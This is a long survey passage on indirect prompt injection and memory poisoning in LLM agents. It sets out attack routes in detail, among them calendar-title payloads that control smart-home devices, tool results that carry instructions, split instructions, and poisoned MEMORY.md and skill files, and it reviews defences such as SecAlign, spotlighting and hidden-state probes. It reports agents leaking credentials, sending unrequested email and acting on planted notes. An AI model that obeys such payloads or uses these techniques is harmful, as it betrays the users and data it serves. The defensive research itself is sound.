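### What changes when an agent does the reading

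An agent can affect all three probabilities. A simple RAG system searches once per question and gives the model a fixed number of passages. An agent may search, open a page, follow a link and search again, so a payload has several chances to enter the context during one task. What the agent has read also influences what it reads next, so one payload can lead it to another. The agent's tools can also turn an instruction into a payment or a deleted file, where a chatbot might only have produced a bad answer.

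#### Calendar invitations that controlled a home

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and an ordinary computer. The assistants ran models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced.

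In most of the demonstrations, the attacker sent a calendar invitation with the payload in its title. When the user later asked Gemini about upcoming events, its main model passed the request to a specialised calendar agent, which returned the event titles, including the payload. The payload contained text imitating the end of the event list, just as forged role markers imitate the end of a turn, followed by text claiming that the user wanted something else done.

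In several cases, Gemini took the extra action one turn later, when the user replied with something like "thanks". It opened the windows of the user's home, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights. A user would have little reason to connect an open window with a meeting title from the previous answer.

Other invitations made the assistant delete an event, start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, or open a website that estimated the user's location from the phone's IP address. One pair of invitations sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android. Google had restricted how the specialised agents could start one another and share context, but the attacks succeeded anyway.

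A calendar is an easier target than a RAG store. When a user asks about the week ahead, the assistant fetches the events for that week, not the five that best match the question. An attacker's invitation therefore has to get onto the calendar with a suitable date, but its title doesn't have to resemble anything the user asks. Users can choose to have invitations added from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they reply, and an attacker who knows the victim can get past the known-senders setting.

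The paper lists 14 attack scenarios, but it infers some of them from other results. It treats phishing as an extension of a spam demonstration and a self-spreading worm as an extension of the email theft, and it relies on earlier work by others for false information saved in memory. It rates 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, but its own list puts ten of the 14 (71%) in that range.

For these ratings, Nassi and colleagues scored likelihood from factors such as the equipment, skill and preparation time an attacker would need, and did not count how often repeated attempts worked. Using the same method, they estimated that a combination of defences would leave a risk between very low and medium. They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google responded with more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that detect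 injections.

#### Tools that pass on what they find

A payload in a web page or issue reaches an agent only if the tool that fetches the text leaves it readable. Unlike in tool poisoning, the tool's developer may be honest. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in 177 tools from 20 widely used MCP servers, including those for GitHub, Slack and Notion. Their program predicted from each tool's description whether the tool could carry an outsider's text to the model. It flagged 143 tools, and the researchers then read their code.

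They found that 132 of the 143 tools (92.3%) passed on external data without sanitising it. This rate covers only tools the program had already flagged as suspicious, not all 177 in the sample or MCP tools in general. If every unflagged tool were safe, the rate for the sample would be about 75%.

A tool without sanitisation can still be harmless. When the researchers ran the flagged tools, 104 of them (72.7%) returned external content in a form that could carry an instruction. Many of the others returned only identifiers, dates or confirmation that a click had worked. Their developers apparently made them safe by accident, while trying to return only what the task required.

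Controlled tests confirmed for 95 tools that an attacker's text could reach the model in usable form. Zhang and colleagues count such a tool as vulnerable whether or not any particular model follows the text. In one full demonstration, a user asked a locally run agent to summarise a web page. The agent followed an instruction on the page and used its browser tool to send stored login data to another server.

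It is not obvious how a server should sanitise an issue or a web page. A bug report legitimately contains instructions, such as the steps for reproducing the bug, and would be useless without them. Only six of the 143 tools had an effective filter. Zhang and colleagues recommend returning less as a safer design. A tool that reports whether a build passed should return only that result, and one that must return free text should keep it separate from text the server generates. Details such as pull request titles and profile biographies need the same care, because other users can edit them.

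#### How far into the task the payload sits

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied which of the first five tool results contained the payload. Each of 20 scenarios had a user request and a sequence of three tools that would fulfil it, such as searching for a file, reading it and saving a note. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate was 60% when the payload was in the first result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third, and 0% in the fourth and fifth.

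Rashidi also recorded whether the agent reached the payload, so the first two probabilities can be separated. The last two columns are calculated from his counts.

| Payload in | Never reached | Reached, not obeyed | Obeyed | P(retrieved) | P(obeyed given retrieved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 2 | 6 | 12 | 90% | 67% |
| Second result | 13 | 3 | 4 | 35% | 57% |
| Third result | 13 | 5 | 2 | 35% | 29% |
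| Fourth result | 16 | 4 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| Fifth result | 19 | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0% |

Most of the drop between the first and second positions occurred because the agent finished before it reached the payload. In one scenario, it looked up the week's meetings, answered the user and never called the tool whose result contained the payload. When it did read a payload in the second result, it obeyed almost as often as when the payload was in the first.

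Rashidi attributes the later decline to unread payloads as well, but the counts don't support this between the second and third positions. The agent failed to reach the payload 13 times at each position, so the whole difference came from how often it obeyed the payload once it got there. It reached the payload only seven times at each position, so that difference could easily be chance. The counts are also approximate, because he judged whether the agent had reached the payload by the number of tools it called, and at least once it called them out of order.

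The zeros at the fourth and fifth positions mostly reflect the design, because no scenario required more than three tools and the agent seldom had a reason to call a fourth. A coding agent may call dozens of tools in one task, and this study does not estimate how such an agent would respond to a payload in the thirtieth result.

For the same reason, Rashidi's proposal to clean only the first result looks risky. He suggests that this would have prevented 67% of the successful attacks, since 12 of the 18 came from that result. But the percentage depends on his short tasks and on testing every position equally often. An attacker who knew about the filter would target text that agents tend to read second.

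Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed a payload at any position, but at the first position it called no tools in nine of the 20 scenarios. In one of these, it described the user's meetings for the week without looking at the calendar. These nine scenarios don't show resistance, because the agent avoided the attack by skipping its task. In the other 11, the agent could have read the payload and never obeyed it. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that obeyed 20% of the time would still have about a 9% chance of resisting 11 times in a row.

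The payload's wording may also have mattered. With the payload in the first position, GPT-4o-mini followed plain requests in 25% of scenarios, claims of authority in 60%, and payloads that assigned it a new persona in 75%. Each style was tested in 20 scenarios, and none of the differences from the authority wording was statistically significant.

#### Instructions in pieces

An agent combines information from several places, so an attacker doesn't have to put a whole instruction in any one of them. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split each malicious instruction into two incomplete fragments and placed them in a long stretch of ordinary text. They added a separate cue to combine the fragments, which didn't name the action or the target.

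The researchers then improved the wording by trial and error. They ran the target agent, had one model score how close the agent had come to the attacker's goal, and had another revise the fragments. The search allowed up to 129 runs per attack and stopped at the first success. They tested seven models, each on 81 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, in simulated email, GitHub and Slack environments.

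The table compares fragments with a complete instruction that went through the same kind of search. The fragments came with about 8,000 tokens of filler text, while the complete instruction had none.

| Model | Complete instruction | Fragments in one text | Fragments in separate tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
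| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3% | 61.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 72.8% | 33.3% |
| Average | 32.8% | 61.4% | 40.7% |

Splitting the instruction within one text worked better than a complete instruction on every model, and far better on Qwen and Gemma. Spreading the fragments over separate tool results was much less reliable. It worked better than a complete instruction on four models, no better on Gemma and worse on the other two. That version also repeated each fragment three times and added an opening note encouraging the agent to remember related information, so the results don't isolate the effect of separating the fragments.

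On four of the models, fragments never succeeded without filler but succeeded in 75.3% of cases with it. For complete instructions, filler slightly reduced the success rate, from 29.3% to 25.3%. Lee and colleagues did not establish why filler helped the fragments. Perhaps two fragments and a cue look like an obvious trick when they are next to each other.

The 61.4% rate is the share of cases in which the search achieved the attacker's goal, not the chance that a planted payload works the first time. To run the search, the attacker has to rehearse on a copy of the target agent. Fragments without any search had a rate of 5.1%, and some of the difference may reflect the number of attempts.

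In a RAG system, an instruction split between two documents would be harder to deliver, because the software has to retrieve both. At the invented 20% retrieval rate used earlier, and assuming the two retrievals are independent, that happens in only 4% of queries. But an agent that has to read a whole email thread will see every message in it, so the attack suits agents better. The attack also weakens any filter that examines one document at a time, so a filter would have to examine the context as a whole.

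#### Payloads that refer to the conversation

An attacker can also make a payload more convincing by mentioning something the user and the agent have already discussed. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can read an earlier conversation but not change it, and can later plant one message in a tool result, web page or email. For example, if an earlier transfer failed, the payload might present the attacker's transfer as the missing step. A compromised plugin could let an attacker read the conversation, and on a public issue tracker anyone can read it.

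The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate of 67.4% on AgentDojo, but in the main results table, 67.4% is the share of user tasks completed under attack, and the overall attack success rate is 33.8%. The benchmark's own payload reached 20.3%, and ChatInject, which copies the model's chat template and needs no knowledge of the conversation, reached 32.3%. On InjecAgent, the new attack reached 87.3% and ChatInject 85.8%. The new attack therefore beat ChatInject, the best existing attack, by 1.5 percentage points on each benchmark.

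Another comparison on AgentDojo suggests that most of the gain came from persuasive writing. The ordinary payload succeeded in 24.6% of cases. Adding a detail from the conversation raised this to 29.5%, rewriting the payload to sound urgent or important raised it to 38.0%, and doing both raised it to 44.6%. The detail added five to seven percentage points, and the rewriting added 13 to 15.

The experiment may underestimate what a well-informed attacker could do. A model wrote the earlier conversations from customer-service records without knowing which benchmark task would follow, so they had no particular connection to it. An attacker who had read the discussion leading up to a real request might find a much better pretext. Success rates also varied by target model, from 11.2% on GLM-5.1 to 41.1% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

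A true detail from the conversation causes a problem for an agent that tries to verify what it reads. The agent can confirm that the transfer failed, but that doesn't show that the user wants to send money to a new account, so it has to check separately whether the user has permitted that.

### Comparing the four routes

The table compares four places where an attacker can plant text. The entries describe the usual case, and individual harnesses differ.

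| | System prompt | Start-up text | Resource an agent reads | RAG passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Permission to edit the prompt, or control of something the application installs | Control of a tool server, skill or project file that the user adopts | An account that can post an issue, or the victim's email address | A way to add a document to the store, which may be as easy as sending an email |
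| When the model receives it | Every request | Usually every session; the body of a skill only when a task needs it | When the agent opens it | When it ranks among the best matches for a question |
| Intended authority | The developer's | From the user's level up to the system's | None | None |
| What the user sees | Nothing | Nothing at loading, though the user may be able to open the file | Often one line reporting a tool call | The answer, sometimes with a link to its source |
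| How long it lasts | Until someone restores the prompt | Until someone edits or removes it | The rest of the conversation, or until the harness condenses it | One conversation, but it returns with each matching question |
| Main safeguard | Control over who can change the prompt | Review before installation and pinning afterwards | Limits on what the agent can do after reading outside text | Control over who can add documents, and limits on where answers can send data |

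From left to right, the attacker generally needs less access, but the payload has less authority and a smaller chance of reaching the model. Attackers can partly make up for this with volume, since sending a thousand emails is easier than getting one change into a company's system prompt.

An attacker can also use one route to reach another. For example, they can plant an instruction in an issue that gets a coding agent to edit its project file.

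## Poisoned memory and configuration that outlast the session

If a planted issue gets a coding agent to edit its own project file, the attack can continue after the maintainer deletes the issue and the developer closes the session, because the harness will load the edited file again in the next session. Memory notes and skills carry the same risk, because the harness saves and reloads them too. Together, these files are the agent's persistent state.

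### Writing first, triggering later

An attack on persistent state has two phases. In the writing phase, the agent reads a poisoned resource during an ordinary task and saves an instruction or a false fact from it. In the trigger phase, perhaps weeks later, the harness reloads the saved text and the agent acts on it.

Suppose one of the issues in the earlier example falsely states that the team sends its build logs to an outside address. The agent summarises the issues as asked and also saves a note about how the team handles logs. A month later, the developer asks for a new build script, and the agent includes a step that sends the logs to the attacker.

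In the first session, the false statement was part of a tool result, which has no authority to give commands. In the second, it is one of the agent's own notes, which some harnesses put in the system prompt. The agent has also reworded the statement without mentioning the issue it came from, so nobody reading the note can tell that a stranger supplied it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering and points out that a defence that inspects the note's content finds nothing wrong.

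### Claude Code's MEMORY.md

Saved notes can have the authority of a system prompt, as Cisco's researchers showed with Claude Code. The agent keeps its notes in files called MEMORY.md, and the version they tested loaded the first 200 lines into the system prompt. The researchers prepared a repository containing a script that npm, a package manager for JavaScript, runs automatically during installation. When the user asked the agent to set up the repository, it offered to install the packages, and the user approved. The script then overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine.

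The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin each answer with a fixed phrase, and the agent did so every time. They then planted notes that presented insecure practices as project requirements. When the user asked where to keep a secret API key, the agent recommended a source file that would go into the shared repository, and gave no warning.

Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including any script running under it, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This is reasonable for the script, which could have stolen the API keys directly. The script also wrote the notes itself, so Cisco's test covers only the trigger phase and doesn't show that a poisoned document can get the model to write such notes.

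### Four ways into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, ICML 2026 workshop) identifies four channels through which agents write to memory. In the first, the agent follows an explicit instruction to remember something. In the second, the system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the model decides what qualifies. In the third, compaction, the harness summarizes the conversation and also saves the summary to memory. In the fourth, the agent turns a completed task into a reusable skill.

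Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases. Each begins with a task that exposes the agent to a payload. A judge model then checks whether the attacker's instruction is in memory, and a new session tests whether the instruction affects the answer to a related request. The researchers tested two assistant agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running gpt-oss-120b. In the table, the "later effect" columns count only cases where the agent had saved the instruction.

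| Attack | OpenClaw, saved | OpenClaw, later effect | HERMES, saved | HERMES, later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Order that waits for the user to say something like "yes" | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Claim repeated so that it survives compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| False fact that looks worth saving | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
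| Invented record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Harmful step in a new skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. HERMES saves information more readily and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also puts its memory in the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieved a memory only when the agent called a search tool.

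HERMES also revises its skills after using them. Dash and colleagues warn that HERMES treats any step that ran without an error as validated, so each use of a skill could further entrench a harmful step. They inferred this from the design and did not measure it over repeated use.

The rates may differ on other models. The tests also simplified some attacks by placing the email, Slack message or web page next to the user's request, labeled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it.

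### Written, recalled and acted on

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and a stronger attack. They used one model to propose payload templates and another to explain why they had failed, repeating the process until they found a template that worked with many documents and false memories. They then tested 700 combinations of a document and a false memory about the user. Of these memories, 500 concerned preferences, beliefs or personal details, and 200 were meant to change how an agent acts.

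The table covers the 200 action memories in a setup where the model decides what to save. The last two columns come from later requests on a related subject.

| Model | Written | Recalled | Acted on, once recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95.0% | 82.0% |
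| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95.0% | 80.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted mainly at the first stage, where it often told the user that the document contained an instruction it would not follow. The later stages started with the false memory already in place, so its 60.0% applies only to the few attacks that get that far. When the researchers ran all the stages together, success on related requests ranged from 3.0% to 66.0% across models, and success on unrelated requests was at most 5.0%.

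Sonnet was much less cautious about false preferences, beliefs and personal details, saving 64.2% of them. A standing order to upload files looks like an attack, but a claim that the user likes a certain brand looks like something an assistant should remember. Developers who tested only dangerous-sounding memories would overestimate how well this model resists memory poisoning.

In some products, a separate model called a memory manager decides what to save. In these tests, the manager received the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document, so the false memory could be saved only if it appeared in the answer. This setup reduced the write rate for action memories on all six models, though the rate was still 82.5% on DeepSeek V4-Pro. The manager also has less chance of detecting the attack, because the claim reaches it in the assistant's own words.

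Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved 24 of the false memories, and Kimi saved 22. The researchers had chosen attacks that had already worked, so Claude's result is consistent with its low rate in the table. These trials confirm that the attack works outside the laboratory, but they don't measure how often it succeeds.

### Agents that look safe in the first session

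An agent that reads a payload can ignore the harmful part but still save it for later. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) tested this in September 2026 on Claude Code and OpenClaw. Both ran DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results provide little evidence of how Claude Code behaves with Anthropic's own models.

The user gave the agent a document containing a general-knowledge question and a request to remember a rule, such as inviting an outside account to every new calendar event. The agent saved the rule in 61.7% to 77.5% of trials, depending on the harness and model. In separate trials that tested poisoned memory in a new session, the agent followed the rule 30.8% to 92.5% of the time.

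Claude Code running Qwen3-Max leaked information in 6.4% of first sessions but in 70.0% of later ones. AgentDojo and InjecAgent end with the first session, so they would miss most of this harm.

Claude Code saved the rule in 83.0% of trials when the request read as if the user had written it, compared with 48.1% when the wording was impersonal. Role confusion would predict that difference. On OpenClaw, however, the rates were almost equal, at 66.7% and 65.2%.

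### AutoRedClaw's results by file

In *AutoRedClaw* (October 2026), Li, Hu and colleagues automated the creation of test cases, using DeepSeek V4 Pro to generate the tasks, the payloads and the simulated files and websites. Their benchmark, RedClaw-Bench, has 330 cases. Of these, 150 test the writing phase (called "inject"), 150 test the trigger phase, and 30 are ordinary injections that take effect in the same session.

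The researchers ran the benchmark on 21 combinations of harness and model, using seven harnesses with up to four models each. The attack success rate exceeded 50% for 12 combinations in the inject phase and 11 in the trigger phase.

These rates are higher than they would be for a random sample of attacks, because Li and colleagues kept only cases that had already worked against OpenClaw running DeepSeek V4 Pro. After 1,500 generated cases, 20.1% had qualified for injection and 46.1% for triggering. On the final benchmark, DeepSeek's rates exceeded 50% on four of its five harnesses in both phases. Without DeepSeek, eight of the remaining 16 combinations exceed 50% for injection and seven for triggering, so neither phase has a majority above 50%.

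The next table gives the average ASR by file, calculated from the paper's detailed results. It covers the five harnesses other than Codex and Claude Code, and leaves out DeepSeek because that model was used in selecting the cases.

| File | What it holds | Inject | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Instructions for the agent | 40.8% | 50.9% |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term notes | 40.6% | 45.4% |
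| USER.md | A profile of the user | 41.6% | 36.9% |
| SOUL.md | The agent's persona and limits | 42.7% | 41.1% |
| Skills | Reusable procedures | 27.8% | 40.3% |

Li and colleagues suggest that SOUL.md may be a better target for injection, but its average is only about two percentage points higher than that of AGENTS.md. Skills were harder to poison, probably because the agent has to find and install a whole package. AGENTS.md had the most influence in the trigger phase, as one would expect of a file written for the agent to follow.

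Codex and Claude Code were tested only on the cases for project files and skills. Codex, running GPT-5.4, wrote the payload into AGENTS.md in 76.7% of cases and acted on an already poisoned AGENTS.md in 63.3%. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote it into CLAUDE.md in 43.3% of cases and acted on a poisoned CLAUDE.md in 13.3%. Ordinary same-session injections succeeded less often than attempts to plant the payload, at 23.3% for Codex and 16.7% for Claude Code, although those cases used different tasks.

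The harness made a large difference. SeClaw, which its developers designed for security, had average rates of 13.0% for injection and 10.5% for triggering, compared with 65.7% and 69.2% for OpenClaw. But SeClaw completed only about half of the users' tasks under attack, while OpenClaw completed roughly three-quarters. Another security-oriented harness, NemoClaw, still had rates above 50% in both phases.

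Multiplying the inject and trigger rates doesn't give the chance of a complete attack, because trigger cases begin with text the researchers planted. That text may be more effective than what an agent would have written after reading a poisoned page.

### Safeguards on saved text

#### Confirming each write

Huang and colleagues tried reminding the agent not to save rules from outside sources, or follow saved rules that could disclose information, unless the user confirmed. In the calendar tests, this cut the write rate for payloads in images and PDFs to between 0% and 6.7%. For plain text, the rate was still 84.4% on Claude Code and 66.7% on OpenClaw. When the memory was already poisoned, the reminder made almost no difference, and both agents still followed the rule in 96.7% of trials.

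A reminder works only if the model obeys it. Pulipaka and colleagues used a program to improve the wording of a similar warning, which reduced the rate at which models saved false preferences and beliefs to 6.2% or less on all six models. An attack adapted to the warning raised the rate to 64.6% on Kimi-K2.6.

The harness could instead enforce confirmation in code by holding every new note until the user approves it. The user would need to see the exact text and its source, not just the agent's explanation. Agents save notes often, so approval fatigue is again a problem. Asking only about notes saved after the agent has read outside text would reduce requests, but a web research agent would still produce many. Confirmation would also not have stopped Cisco's script, which changed the files without going through the agent.

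#### Labelling the origin

If the harness records where each note came from, a stranger's claim can't become a user preference merely because the agent reworded it. The harness has to keep the label outside the text, where the model can't change it, and copy it to any summary or skill based on the note. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) combines the label with a score for how trustworthy the content seems:

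trust = min(trust in origin, trust in content)

Under this rule, a note written in a confident tone gets no more trust than its source deserves. A score based only on content is easy to manipulate because a false note can sound reasonable. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a screen that examined content rejected none of 360 poisoned memories.

The same study found that ranking memories by origin is difficult. One version was statistically indistinguishable from no defence (p = 0.80). A corrected version penalised untrusted notes so heavily that they could not outrank even a moderately relevant trusted one, so the agent would also lose useful information from outside.

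A better use of the label is to limit what a note can authorise. The agent could still read the note about build logs, but the harness would not accept it as permission to send them anywhere. The evidence for such systems is preliminary. *MemLineage* (2026) signs each entry and records which entries the agent derived from it, but its tests used scripted behaviour instead of calls to real models.

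#### Expiry

Deleting old notes limits how long a poisoned note can remain in memory. Suppose each day there is an independent 20% chance that the user asks for something that triggers the note. The chance of at least one trigger is then about 79% if the harness keeps the note for a week, and more than 99% if it keeps it for a month. Expiry therefore works better against payloads with rare triggers than against those tied to common tasks. For common tasks, it does little unless the limit is very short, and a short limit also deletes useful notes.

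Poisoned notes seem to lose some influence with ordinary use. Huang and colleagues gave the agents up to five harmless tasks before the trigger. They report no consistent decline, but after five tasks the attack's success rate was lower in all eight combinations of harness and scenario. The drop ranged from about 3 to 37 percentage points, and the attack still succeeded in more than 60% of trials in six of the eight combinations.

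A harness can also remove notes selectively. *Forget to Improve* (2026) scores notes for usefulness, harm and origin, and reports that within three rounds the time poisoned notes stayed in memory fell to a fifth, while genuine ones remained. Much of the protection came from the origin check, since scoring usefulness alone did not protect the memory. For either method, the harness should count a note's age from its original source, or the agent could renew a poisoned note by rewriting it.

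#### Keeping memory out of the system prompt

Anthropic's fix takes little effort and removes authority that saved notes should not have. The MPBench results are consistent with this: saved payloads influenced later sessions far more often on HERMES, which puts its memory in the system prompt, than on OpenClaw. But HERMES also loads its memory every time, while OpenClaw had to search for it, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from authority rather than from simply being in the context.

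A note can be harmful without system authority, because the agent may rely on it as fact. Retrieving only the notes that seem relevant doesn't always keep a poisoned one out. When Pulipaka and colleagues retrieved the five stored memories most similar to each request, false action memories appeared for at least 98% of unrelated agent tasks.

#### Rollback

Rollback restores an earlier copy of the agent's files. It is the only one of these safeguards meant to repair an agent after a successful attack, but restoring MEMORY.md alone may not be enough. Cisco's script also changed Claude Code's global settings so that a command ran before every prompt and added text to the context. It changed the user's shell configuration too, which turned automatic memory back on each time Claude Code started. A complete rollback has to restore all of these files from a backup that the agent cannot alter.

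The user also has to know which copy is clean. If the poisoning happened a month ago, restoring a clean copy discards a month of legitimate notes. A harness with a record of each note's source could delete the poisoned note and everything derived from it, and keep the rest.

Asking the agent to clean its own memory is less reliable. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems and four models. Some agents removed the payload, but others moved risky instructions into more trusted files. Some models refused to carry out a malicious instruction but left it in memory, where a weaker model could later obey it. Even a perfect rollback can't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email or leaking a password.

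## Training models and filtering inputs to resist injected instructions

Developers can try to keep the model from obeying injected instructions, rather than repair a poisoned agent afterwards. They have three main approaches.

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Example contexts with planted commands, and the response the model should give | A model with changed weights |
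| Marking | Outside text, with a record of where it came from | The same text, with its origin marked in the characters or the input vectors |
| Detection | A passage, or the model's hidden states after reading it | A score, which the harness uses to block the text or warn the agent |

### Training on planted commands

In 2024, OpenAI researchers described training models to follow the instruction hierarchy using two kinds of examples. In the first, text at different levels agrees. The researchers split one request into parts, such as a poem's subject and its language, put the parts at different levels, and trained the model to respond to the whole request. In the second, lower-ranking text conflicts with higher-ranking text, and the model is trained to respond as if the conflicting lower-ranking text were absent. For example, if a user asks for a summary of issues and one contains a planted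 command, the model should give an ordinary summary. A model trained only on conflicts might learn to ignore all lower-ranking text, including reasonable requests from users.

StruQ, published the same year by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, puts the request and the outside data in separate sections of the prompt. A program marks the sections with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those markers from the data. The researchers fine-tune the model on examples in this format. Some examples have an extra instruction planted in the data, and the correct response ignores it and answers only the request.

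SecAlign, from an overlapping group, also shows the model the response it should avoid. Each example has a context x containing a planted instruction, a preferred response y⁺ that does the user's task, and a rejected response y⁻ that obeys the plant. Training then minimises the loss used in direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

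Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the original model, β a constant and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training raises the probability of y⁺ more than that of y⁻, relative to the original model. The planted instructions are mostly ordinary tasks, so the model can't succeed just by recognising requests that sound malicious. Training on them should, in principle, teach the model to judge text by its source instead of memorising attacks.

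#### A later test of SecAlign

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compared SecAlign-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, the model it was fine-tuned from. Each model acted as an email assistant with a tool for sending mail. In half of the runs, the user asked only for a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. Each email the assistant read included either a neutral clause, such as one saying an automated reply would be fine, or a claim that the assistant already had authority to reply. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

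| User's request | Clause in the email | Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Read only | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies allowed | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies allowed | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign did much worse than the original model. The false claim of authority added only three to four percentage points for either model, so it doesn't explain the gap. Both models mostly failed to detect that the user hadn't asked for a reply. The system prompt may have contributed to this, since it included an instruction to act directly when appropriate, without checking with the user.

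Neither Llama nor SecAlign sent anything when tested on 4,300 cruder injections written by people. But when asked to flag suspicious emails, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. This may be because the preferred responses in SecAlign's training ignore the planted text, which could also teach the model not to mention it. The result comes from one fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show that hierarchy training generally has this side effect.

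### Marking outside text

In 2024, Microsoft researchers introduced spotlighting, in which the harness marks outside text and the system prompt describes the marking to the model. The harness can put delimiters around the text, insert a special character between words, or encode the whole text so that it no longer looks like ordinary language. Delimiters are the easiest to forge. Inserted characters mark the whole passage, and encoding marks it more strongly, but a weaker model may misread encoded text. None of these methods requires retraining. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists spotlighting among Microsoft's defences, alongside strengthened system prompts and a detector called Prompt Shields.

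Another way to mark text is to change the vectors that represent it. If e is a token's usual input vector, the model can receive

e′ = e + s

for outside text, where s is a vector that it has learned to associate with data. Other designs rotate e instead. Every token then carries a mark of its origin, whereas a role marker sits only at the boundary. An attacker can write any characters but can't choose the vectors. The experiments by Zhan and colleagues give some reason to expect this to work, because changing only the vectors at a forged marker changed how often the attack succeeded.

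Separate vectors require training, and researchers have tested them mostly on small open models. As with the tokenizer option, only whoever runs the model can apply them. They also don't distinguish a false comment from the rest of a genuine tool result, because the whole result gets the same mark.

### Detectors that read the text

A text classifier scores how closely a passage resembles an injection, and the harness can discard passages that score above a threshold. A classifier is usually much smaller than the agent's model and works with any agent, but it is typically trained on known attacks, so it may miss new ones.

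Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's classifiers on the pairs of emails described above. The two emails in each pair differed in only one clause, and neither contained stock attack phrases. The classifiers had to separate the 4,200 emails that claimed authority from the 4,200 that didn't. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

These scores show that the classifiers miss attacks that lack familiar wording. Another text classifier might still separate the two groups, since the clauses do differ in wording, and a developer could train one to spot claims of authority. But it would also flag an email whose sender really did have permission, because the email doesn't contain the information needed to tell a true claim from a false one.

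### Detectors that read hidden states

Dong and colleagues trained probes to detect injections from the agent's hidden states. With only 256 training examples, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.909 for Qwen3-8B on unfamiliar tasks, attacks and agent instructions. But probes trained on small datasets did far better on their training data than on new data, which suggests they had partly learned shortcuts. The gap narrowed as the training set grew.

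A probe needs access to a model's hidden states, which customers of a closed model don't have. As a possible workaround, Dong and colleagues fed records of other models' runs to Qwen3-8B and applied Qwen3-8B's probe to the hidden states it produced. The probe performed about as well as probes built for those other models, so a company could run a small open model beside a closed agent as a detector.

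A model may register an injection and still obey it, so Dong and colleagues used the probe's score to decide when to intervene. If the score is high, the harness starts the model's reasoning with a short warning about injections, and the model continues from there. In difficult AgentDojo settings, this lowered the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B.

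A warning also does little harm when the alarm is false, and false alarms would be common because real injections are rare. In the strictest test set for one of the models, GLM-5.2, 24.5% of the decisions came after an injected tool result, but in the GitHub census, hidden attacks made up only about one in 3.3 million items. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless items would raise about 33,000 false alarms for each hidden attack. Blocking every flagged item would be unworkable, but an extra sentence of reasoning for each one might be acceptable.

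An attacker who knew about the probe would look for payloads that both hijack the agent and get a low probe score. Dong and colleagues selected only for hijacking the agent. Their closest test, which was far less than a determined attacker could try, added a request to the tool result asking the model not to represent the injection internally. The request had no effect on Qwen3-8B and lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.956 on Gemma-4-31B.

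### The public competition

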